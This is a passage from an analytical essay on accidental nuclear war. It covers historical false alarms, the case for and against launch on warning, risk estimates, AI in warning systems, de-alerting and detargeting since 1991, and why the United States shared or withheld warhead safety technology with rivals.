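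A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine about 15. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Against a submarine attack, that leaves eight minutes for everything up to and including the decision. Even with 30 minutes' warning, the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options, according to Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

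William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took a call reporting that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. The call was probably about the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

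### Why fire before the warheads land?

Missile silos cannot move, and the enemy knows where they are, so the missiles may be destroyed if the president waits for proof of an attack. Launch on warning saves them by firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, but missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled if the warning is false. According to the National Security Archive (2019), government planners saw this problem around 1960 and thought it essential not to fire missiles on a false warning. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

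Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, disagreed and supported adding the option to the war plan in the late 1970s. He argued that the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack American silos if the missiles might already have been launched. Odom wanted the option cancelled, arguing in a 1979 memorandum that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. President Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning but not to rely on it irrevocably. That might deter an attack without committing the president to a launch. But maintaining this uncertainty requires missiles and crews that can launch within minutes, which also makes a mistaken launch possible.

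In practice, the procedures favour launching. Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said official policy was to be able to absorb a first strike, but that commanders had built a system that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the president. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised it, but neither ended it.

Most deployed American warheads are on submarines, and an attack on the silos cannot destroy those at sea. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* therefore argues that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch from land. The command system is a harder problem, because if an attack destroyed the leadership and its communications, the submarines might survive but never receive an order. Blair proposes making command posts survivable and getting the president to one quickly, so that the decision whether to launch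 can wait.

### The training tape and the faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

Newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake were misleading, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure.

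Officers recognised the error because satellites and radars showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says that officials decided after six minutes that they did not need to act immediately. Later records look less reassuring. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. The alarm reached the second stage. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters", and Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained privately of complacency about false alerts.

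At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the alert bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack too.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

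Officers at all the command posts doubted the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific commander's emergency aircraft, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that the alarm was false. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault ran the system the same way and set off the bomber alert again.

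Sources disagree about whether one false alarm happened in November 1979 or June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom reported that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation puts the November alarm at 8:50 in the morning, and the chip that turned zeros into twos in June could easily have produced the number 2,200.

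Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to war, because people had recognised the errors and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would hold, although he also called the situation very serious. Scott Sagan was less confident, pointing out that officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

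NORAD changed the format of its test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing data. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's reports against direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. But GAO's 1981 audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and inadequate computers for wider faults in the system, and a later GAO review found that false reports had continued.

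### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) traced the probable cause to sunlight. The satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up, and high clouds apparently reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

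Petrov reported a false alarm before he could know it was one, reasoning that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Soviet radars could not yet check the warning, because they would detect warheads only about 15 minutes before impact. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces, praises Petrov's judgement but doubts the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war, in a 2022 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov and a decision, and the computer had probably sent the alarm upwards automatically. The Soviet Union also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before firing. According to Podvig, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepares the forces to receive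 a launch order. Chatham House also treats that command as the likely danger.

Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as Soviet sensors improved. Few Soviet documents are public, so neither view is certain, but Podvig's is more convincing for 1983, when the satellites were new and unreliable. Even so, a preliminary command would have removed one barrier to a launch at a time of severe tension.

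### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian planners feared that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. They saw within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

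President Boris Yeltsin said soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. One former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares such claims with Russian accounts, most of which are much less alarming. A former Russian diplomat wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

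Officials had reasons to dramatise the event. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to stop a rival service from taking it over. The Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. The evidence supports the view that the alarm was real and that operators resolved it quickly, but it does not support the claim that the president was about to order a launch.

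### A real missile, fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and nobody died. According to Pakistan's military, the missile flew for less than seven minutes, more than half of that time over Pakistan, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. India waited two days before publicly blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

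In this case the radars had detected a real missile, so a second sensor would have confirmed the report. Pakistan had to judge whether India had meant to fire, and only India could tell it. Pakistan did not retaliate, perhaps because there was only one missile and no crisis at the time. If the two armies had been mobilising, the same flight would have been much harder to dismiss.

### Why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

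Suppose that sensors catch 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any day in peacetime is one in a million. Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensors would catch 99 of them. They would also give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 0.1% of alarms would be real, so an officer who dismissed one would almost certainly be right.

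If the daily chance of attack in a severe crisis were 1 in 100, there would be 1,000 attacks over 100,000 such days. The sensors would detect 990 of them and also produce 99 false alarms. With the same equipment, about 91% of alarms would now be real. A leader would have good reason to believe an alarm, but one in eleven would still be false.

These results depend heavily on the inputs, as the last two rows show.

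| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in a million | 1 day in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 day in 100 | 50% |
| Crisis less severe than leaders think | 1 in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 9% |

False alarms may well become more common in a crisis, because commanders rush new equipment into use and change their routines, as they did during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders can also misjudge their enemy. In the last row of the table, that mistake would make them 91% sure of an attack when the true probability was 9%.

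A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If one sensor reports an attack in the crisis and an equally good one reports nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. American officers made this kind of check in 1979 and 1980.

The calculation treats all alarms alike, whereas Petrov drew a conclusion from the number of missiles reported. It also leaves out the other side's reaction. If one country's bombers start their engines, the other may raise its own alert, which would seem to confirm the first alarm. Most importantly, the calculation gives only the chance that an alarm is real, and a leader also has to compare the consequences of waiting and firing. If enough weapons can survive an attack, as Schelling wanted, it makes sense to wait even when there is a 91% chance that the alarm is real. Others have proposed de-alerting,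 which means lengthening the time needed to launch.

### How large is the yearly risk?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly chance of such a war using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to produce a disaster. The calculation uses estimates of how often false alarms and crises occur, and how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. The resulting 90% range for the yearly chance of war was about 0.02% to 7%.

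The top of that range is 350 times the bottom. Over fifty years, the lower figure implies a 1% chance of war and the upper one a 97% chance. The historical record is evidence against the upper figure, because a constant risk of 7% a year would have left only about a 3% chance of getting from 1979 to 2026 without such a war. The record provides almost no evidence for or against the lower figure.

In 2008 Hellman, who also analysed the 1957 safety limits, estimated a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5% for a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. His estimate covers different routes to war, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation used a simpler calculation. If each of twenty known incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was 82%. That result depends on the 1 in 100 figure, which is an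 assumption.

Better records could improve estimates of how often sensors fail. They would help much less in estimating the chance that a president launches on a false alarm because, as Blair notes, even the worst Cold War alarms never reached the president.

### AI inside warning and command systems

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and it doesn't address how AI may shape the information those humans see. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, under human authority.

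In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. He worried more about AI influencing decisions indirectly. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model, and its error might reach the president in a briefing that never mentions AI. He wanted analysts to disclose when they use AI. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under stress.

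AI could also reduce the danger. Shanahan accepts that it might improve early warning, and a system that recognised sunlight on clouds would not have raised the alarm that Petrov had to judge. But the designers of Petrov's satellites were already proud that a computer assessed the signals instead of a person. A more accurate system might produce fewer false alarms but make operators less willing to question those that remain. And if AI helped an enemy to find submarines and mobile missiles, leaders would have more reason to fire early, however good their own warning was.

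Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, consider a promise of human control inadequate and propose limiting the risk of accidental launch to, for example, less than 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the method from nuclear power regulation. Engineers would start with an error, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and multiply the chances that each later safeguard fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that such an error happens once a year. Automatic checks miss it one time in 1,000, operators miss it one time in 1,000, and a leader who receives the false alarm launches one time in 10. The yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, which is at the limit. If operators trust the machine so much that they miss one error in 10, the risk rises to 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the limit, even though a human is still involved at every step.

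The proposed limit covers the whole command system, with or without AI. Even the lowest figure in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's range, about 1 in 5,000 a year, is 2,000 times the limit. If their range is roughly right, existing systems would fail the test even without AI. Proving that a system passes would be harder than building one that does, because nobody can simulate enough realistic crises to measure how often a president would believe a false alarm. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

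## Did taking weapons off alert make accidental war less likely?

De-alerting deliberately makes nuclear weapons take hours or days to fire, so that leaders have more than a few minutes to judge an alarm. In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to take thousands of nuclear weapons off alert or out of service, and what followed is the best evidence on how much such steps help.

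### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which were short-range weapons for battlefields and naval combat. It would also take its bombers and some of its long-range missiles off alert. He had not negotiated any of this with Moscow. Dick Cheney, who had removed the SRAM missile from the alert bombers a year earlier, issued the orders the next day. Kidder reviewed the orders that December to assess what they meant for weapon safety.

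| Weapons | Cheney's order |
|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and short-range Lance missiles | Store securely, then destroy |
| Bombs and depth charges for naval aircraft | Remove from ships and naval air bases; destroy about half |
| Nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships and attack submarines | Bring ashore and store |
| About 40 alert bombers, out of a force of 280 | Stand down and store their weapons |
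| Minuteman II missiles | Take off alert at once, dismantle later |
| Mobile versions of two land-based missiles | Cancel |
| SRAM II, the planned successor to the SRAM | Cancel |

The bomber order ended ground alert. In 1962, about half of a force of more than 1,500 bombers had stood ready for take-off, according to *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Livermore weapons laboratory (Bailey and Barish, 1998). To take the missiles off alert, maintenance crews disabled all 450 Minuteman IIs in no more than two days, according to a Strategic Air Command history cited by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015).

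Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, matched most of Bush's promises on 5 October. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia and added a somewhat deeper cut in tactical weapons for aircraft. The three presidents' statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. According to Podvig (2025), the Soviet Union did not keep bombers on airborne or ground alert, so Moscow could not give a real equivalent of the American order to take bombers off alert.

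### Why the hurry?

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the country was breaking up, with tactical nuclear weapons spread across it. The ones built before the early 1980s had no coded locks, according to Blair's *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), so a group that captured one would have had fewer obstacles to using it.

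In the early 1990s the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. The Soviet military had begun moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics but had not finished when Bush spoke. Sokov and Potter say that control of these weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a paramount concern in Moscow.

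Fear that Moscow would lose control of its nuclear weapons was one of several motives in Washington. Bush's advisers also wanted to save money and had less use for nuclear weapons overseas now that the Cold War was over, and opposition to the weapons was growing in Germany and South Korea. The fear about Soviet weapons better explains the speed of Bush's announcement than the full list of measures in it. Taking American bombers off alert did not directly secure Soviet warheads in Azerbaijan, though it may have made it easier for Gorbachev to respond.

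The same fear was a reason not to seek a treaty. Negotiators would have had to agree on definitions, numbers and inspections while the Soviet government was collapsing, and the US Senate would then have had to approve the result. But small teams on each side could prepare unilateral promises in weeks. The US Joint Chiefs proposed eliminating every tactical weapon at sea, but civilian officials in the defence secretary's office insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The government did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

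Gorbachev proposed a legally binding follow-up treaty on tactical weapons, with verification. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

### What nobody could check

The promises came with no inspections and no agreed count of the weapons each side started with. Some of the withdrawn weapons were to go to "central storage", which the two governments defined differently. Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases with the missiles, ships and aircraft, while Russians took it to mean any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, including those at naval bases. In 2007 the head of the custodians' organisation said Russia could put tactical weapons back on ships and submarines "if necessary".

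Russia has said since 2004 that it cut its tactical arsenal by 75%. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991), the CIA estimated that the pledges would destroy almost that share, but doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out. The chief of the Russian custodians later said that the pledges had required a cut of only 64%. If the Soviet Union had 22,000 tactical weapons, as one unofficial estimate suggests, the difference between 75% and 64% is about 2,400 weapons. Outsiders can't check either percentage without knowing the size of the original arsenal.

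Estimates of the combined effect also differ. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons were withdrawn, while Sokov and Potter estimate that the initiatives cut at least 25,000. The United States finished its share in 2003, five years late. Russia announced in 2004 that it was no longer bound by the promises, but it probably fulfilled them anyway, and in 2018 it called them "fully relevant".

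### Which dangers became smaller?

Taking weapons off alert most clearly helped to prevent accidents. Crews no longer started the engines of bombers with nuclear weapons aboard, so a fire like the one at Grand Forks in 1980 would no longer threaten them. Bush's programme included the operating restrictions that Kidder had recommended in July 1991, except the ban on moving warheads by air. It also sped up the retirement of older weapons without modern safety devices. Theft and unauthorised use also became less likely, since fewer weapons were at sea or near a front line.

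Taking weapons off alert did much less to reduce the risk of a launch on a false alarm. An alert bomber is the least dangerous weapon to launch by mistake, because its crew can turn round, while a missile can't be recalled. The Minuteman II order removed 450 missiles that could have been launched on a false warning, but in 1998 the United States still had 550 land-based missiles with about 2,000 warheads. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia study (Karas, 2001), counted 468 of those missiles on alert. The changes in 1991 also gave a president no more time to decide how to respond to a false warning.

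Blair called the events of 1991 "wholesale de-alerting". Bailey and Barish disagreed, because they counted weapons as de-alerted only if the military intended to keep them and might need them again. In 1991 that meant the bombers and some stored cruise missiles. The Minuteman IIs were due to be destroyed under an arms treaty, and the last of their silos was gone by the end of 1997, so nobody had to plan how to bring them back in a crisis. The events of 1991 therefore show that governments can stand forces down fast, but they provide little evidence of how de-alerted missiles would affect a confrontation.

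### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming their long-range missiles at any country. A missile's computer can store several targets, and a setting determines which one it uses. According to the White House (1994), the Trident and Peacekeeper missiles would hold no target information. The older Minuteman III computers needed a constant reference for alignment, so crews would set them to points in the ocean. Russia told the United States that its measures were comparable, but the agreement included no way to check this.

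Blair testified in 1997 that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" while leaving the wartime targets in their memories. The General Staff could restore those targets over a computer network in ten seconds, and the United States could re-aim its missiles just as fast. Blair wrote in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (2007) that detargeting had not added even one second to an American launch, because crews had always selected a war plan as part of the launch procedure, and the plan supplied the targets.

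What detargeting protects against therefore depends on why the missile flies:

- If an American missile launched through a technical fault, it would land in the ocean.
- If a Russian missile did, according to Blair, it would automatically switch back to its main wartime target.
- A crew launching without authority could select a real target.
- A president responding to a false alarm would order a war plan, and the targets would come with it.

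Detargeting thus helps in only the first case, which is probably the least likely of the four. Blair's account of the Russian missiles rests on his own research, and nobody outside Russia could confirm it. But Bailey and Barish, who opposed nearly all his other proposals, agreed that the arrangement was unverifiable and that either side could undo it in minutes. Detargeting costs almost nothing, and the Pentagon told Congress in 2011 that it was continuing the practice (Aftergood 2012, *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting*).

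At a 1997 summit, Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant removing the missiles' targets, not their warheads, according to the Arms Control Association. Targets can be restored in seconds, while putting warheads back can take days or weeks.

### From a switch to an empty missile

The simplest physical measure is to turn a switch, already in every Minuteman silo, that maintenance workers use to stop launch commands from reaching the missile. If workers left every switch in that position, neither a president reacting to a false alarm nor a rogue crew in a control centre could fire the missiles until someone had travelled to each silo. Restoring 450 missiles to alert would take between about half a day and several days, according to estimates in the Union of Concerned Scientists'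 *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert*.

Longer delays require more dismantling. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, compared four levels.

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Drop quick-launch options from the war plans and remove target data properly | Many hours for the targets, many days for the procedures |
| Turn the silo switches, and send submarines on patrol without an electronic part needed for launch | About a day for most of the force |
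| Take warheads off missiles but keep them in neighbouring silos or submarine tubes | Days to weeks |
| Move all warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months |

In the third arrangement, 225 silos would hold missiles and another 225 would hold their warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry 11 unarmed missiles, with warheads in another 11 tubes. With some bomber weapons in storage, the force would have about 500 warheads, which Blair thought would be dispersed widely enough for many to survive an attack.

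Keeping every warhead in a few depots would delay a launch the longest, but if both countries did this, a government that had hidden a handful of weapons could destroy most of the other's arsenal. Blair acknowledged this danger, and wanted inspectors to account for every warhead and other nuclear states to join before any country took that step. Cheating on the shorter delays would be less dangerous but harder to detect. An inspector can see that a missile has no warhead, but a switch that was off during a visit may be on an hour later.

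Another approach is to start with weapons that are due to be cut anyway. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), a Scientific American article by Blair and two Princeton physicists, proposed immediately making the submarine cuts that future treaties would probably require. Karas, who doubted most de-alerting schemes, found this kind more promising because nobody would need to restore the weapons. Bailey and Barish objected that Russia would get the American cuts without having to make its own.

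### Would a race to restore alert be worse?

Suppose two rivals have each disabled 400 missiles. In a crisis both begin to restore them at a steady pace, but one country needs 12 hours and the other 48. After 12 hours the faster country has 400 missiles ready and the slower one has 100. For the next day and a half, the faster country's leaders may be tempted to attack while they are ahead. The slower country's leaders can foresee this, so they have a reason to start restoring their missiles early and in secret.

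Bailey and Barish called this a "regeneration race" and made it central to their case. They expected hurried crews to cut corners on safety and security. They also worried that a president might refuse to restore alert for fear of looking aggressive, leaving the missiles exposed. A peacetime government might not want to pay to keep crews in practice.

The danger depends on how much the faster country could gain. If its rival also had 200 warheads on submarines that nobody could find, destroying the disabled missiles would not prevent retaliation, and being 300 missiles ahead would matter little. Schelling's point about vulnerable forces therefore supports de-alerting silos while leaving submarines at sea able to respond. It is also a reason against any scheme that would make a submarine return to port for a missing part.

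Blair's main reply was that a race to ready weapons is already possible. In Karas's figures for 1998, about 2,330 of some 6,750 American strategic warheads were on alert. The rest included all the bomber weapons and most of the submarine warheads, and a government could start readying them on the first day of a crisis. This is a fair answer to the claim that present forces are stable, but it doesn't show that adding the silo missiles to the race would be harmless. Others question whether the United States would need to race at all. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called the reasoning behind alert circular, because each side keeps forces on alert in response to the other's.

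Karas thought a false warning was most likely to start a war during a crisis, when governments might well put their weapons back on alert. In the earlier example with invented odds, only 0.1% of peacetime alarms were real, against 91% in a severe crisis. If both sides restore alert as tension rises, de-alerting gives leaders extra time mainly when they are already likely to dismiss an alarm. A government therefore can't count on it at the height of a crisis, though it might help early in one, before crews have reached the silos, and it would have helped during false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980.

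Taking missiles off alert may not give the president more time to decide. General Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued in 1997 that leaders would still feel pressure to order a launch before the first warhead landed, because the attack could kill them or cut their communications. He was right about the pressure, but a delay can give the president time to cancel a mistaken order. If the missiles need a day to become ready, a president who orders a launch on a false alarm will learn within about half an hour that nothing has exploded. The president can then stop the launch, but only if all the forces covered by the order are slow and the cancellation gets through.

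Ford's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* proposed a compromise in which the United States would keep the ability to launch on warning, which may deter an attacker, but would invest in forces and command posts that gave the president good options after an attack. Because forces would stay on alert, there would be no race to restore it in a crisis. However, the proposal would not physically stop a frightened president from launching early, as a switch in a silo would.

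### Alert forces after New START

In 2007 an American ambassador told a United Nations committee that American nuclear forces "are not and have never been on 'hair-trigger alert'". Blair replied that Minuteman crews could fire within one or two minutes of an order, and submarine crews in about twelve. Both statements can be partly true, because "hair trigger" can mean that a weapon goes off too easily or that it can be fired very quickly. Locks and two-person rules address only the first problem.

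The number of ready warheads has fallen much further than the time needed to fire them. Karas's 1998 table implies that the United States and Russia had about 6,200 on alert, though he thought its count of Russian submarines was probably far too high. Blair's estimate for 2007 was 2,654. For January 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 2,100 worldwide, nearly all of them American or Russian. American land-based missiles still need only about two minutes to launch. Russia has traditionally depended on land-based missiles even more than the United States has. In 1997 its incoming defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that these missiles could launch within a few tens of seconds and that two-thirds of the force's launchers were in constant readiness.

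China long kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, but it appears to be moving towards higher alert as it loads missiles into silos. Any new de-alerting agreement between the United States and Russia would have to take account of China raising its alert level while they lowered theirs.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Two days before it expired, senators took testimony on competition without those limits at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026).

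The treaty never regulated alert, so its end did not by itself make any weapon quicker to fire. But either country may now put more warheads on missiles that are already on alert. A Trident II that carries four warheads has room for eight, so a submarine's crew could fire twice as many on the same order. On land, extra warheads make each silo a more valuable target, which gives leaders a stronger reason to launch before an attack arrives. Karas noted in 1998 that Russia's multiple-warhead missiles created this incentive.

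The loss of inspections matters most for the deeper forms of de-alerting, which depend on counting warheads. Much of that loss came before the treaty expired. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without a treaty, a US president could still order the silo switches turned, as Bush did with the Minuteman IIs, but Russia would have to trust the United States that it had been done.

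## Why would a state help a rival make its weapons safe?

A nuclear explosion at a Soviet or Pakistani base could kill people in neighbouring countries, and the owner might mistake it for an attack. Other governments therefore benefit if the owner has good locks and safety devices, even if they would prefer it to have no weapons. Yet the United States has often refused to share its own safety technology. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compared four cases to try to explain why.

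| Recipient | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Shared |

Ding argues that rivals can share a simple device without much trust, but that sharing a complex one requires their engineers to trust each other. Any competent engineer can build a combination lock like the earliest American ones, so an American could describe one without revealing how a warhead works. A modern lock or a strong link has to fit the warhead's circuits, so engineers helping with one must discuss how the other country's weapon arms itself and how it might fail. Both governments treat that information as secret. The recipient also has to believe that a lock its rival designed contains no hidden way to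 disable the weapon.

With Russia, the engineers had time to build that trust. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and worked together on basic physics. In December 1994 their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let experts share unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

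A fear that safety help would also improve a rival's weapons would explain American officials' four decisions just as well, and more simply. The Soviet Union and Russia already had advanced arsenals, so safety advice could teach them little about building bombs. China was well behind, and Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favors incident reporting over technical help because of the same fear. Domestic politics explains the Soviet case less well, since helping the main enemy around the time of the Cuban missile crisis should have been the hardest decision to defend.

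In the early 1980s, Harold Agnew, a physicist and retired director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site, where his hosts asked for help with coded locks. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This argument was weak because the treaty's ban on helping others make weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough for the treaty to count it as an existing one. The argument was much stronger against helping Pakistan. Ding's theory suggests that the United States could have shared the locks if the Chinese wanted only basic ones.

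Sharing an idea also doesn't ensure that the other side will use it. According to Blair, Soviet tactical weapons built before the early 1980s had no coded locks, although the Americans had shared the basic technology about twenty years earlier.

### What stopped the laboratories from helping China?

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and championed cooperation with both Russia and China, so his account is an advocate's. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. The Americans thought Russia might already have helped China with locks.

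Chinese weapons scientists wanted to work on warhead safety. Hecker proposed starting with basic science, to build enough trust for the more sensitive subjects. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and an interagency committee supervised the contacts. The laboratories lost many of the close ties they had formed. Their main joint achievement was a June 1998 demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

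The programme collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah then assessed the damage for the director of central intelligence. It found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including basic design information on the W88, and had probably speeded up its work as a result. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to weigh how laboratory contacts helped safety and command and control before ending them. China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories for the next few years.

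From late 2003 both sides tried to revive the programme. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's warhead development, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him the wording mattered because many people in China had believed the Cox committee, and the country's weapons pioneers had lost their reputation even among friends and relatives.

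Hecker says the engineers were willing and the politicians stopped them, which supports the domestic politics explanation. But he also thought engineers needed to trust each other before they could discuss warhead safety, as Ding's theory predicts. The two explanations can be combined. Politics limited how long the engineers could keep meeting, and they never met long enough to get to the difficult subjects.

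The fear of strengthening China's weapons also had some basis. Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. That same week, China carried out a test that, according to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads. These warheads would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did serve safety, by demonstrating insensitive explosive. As in the United States, the same test programme served both safety and modernisation, so Americans who helped with safety could not be sure they weren't also helping with modernisation.

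### Paying to secure the Soviet arsenal

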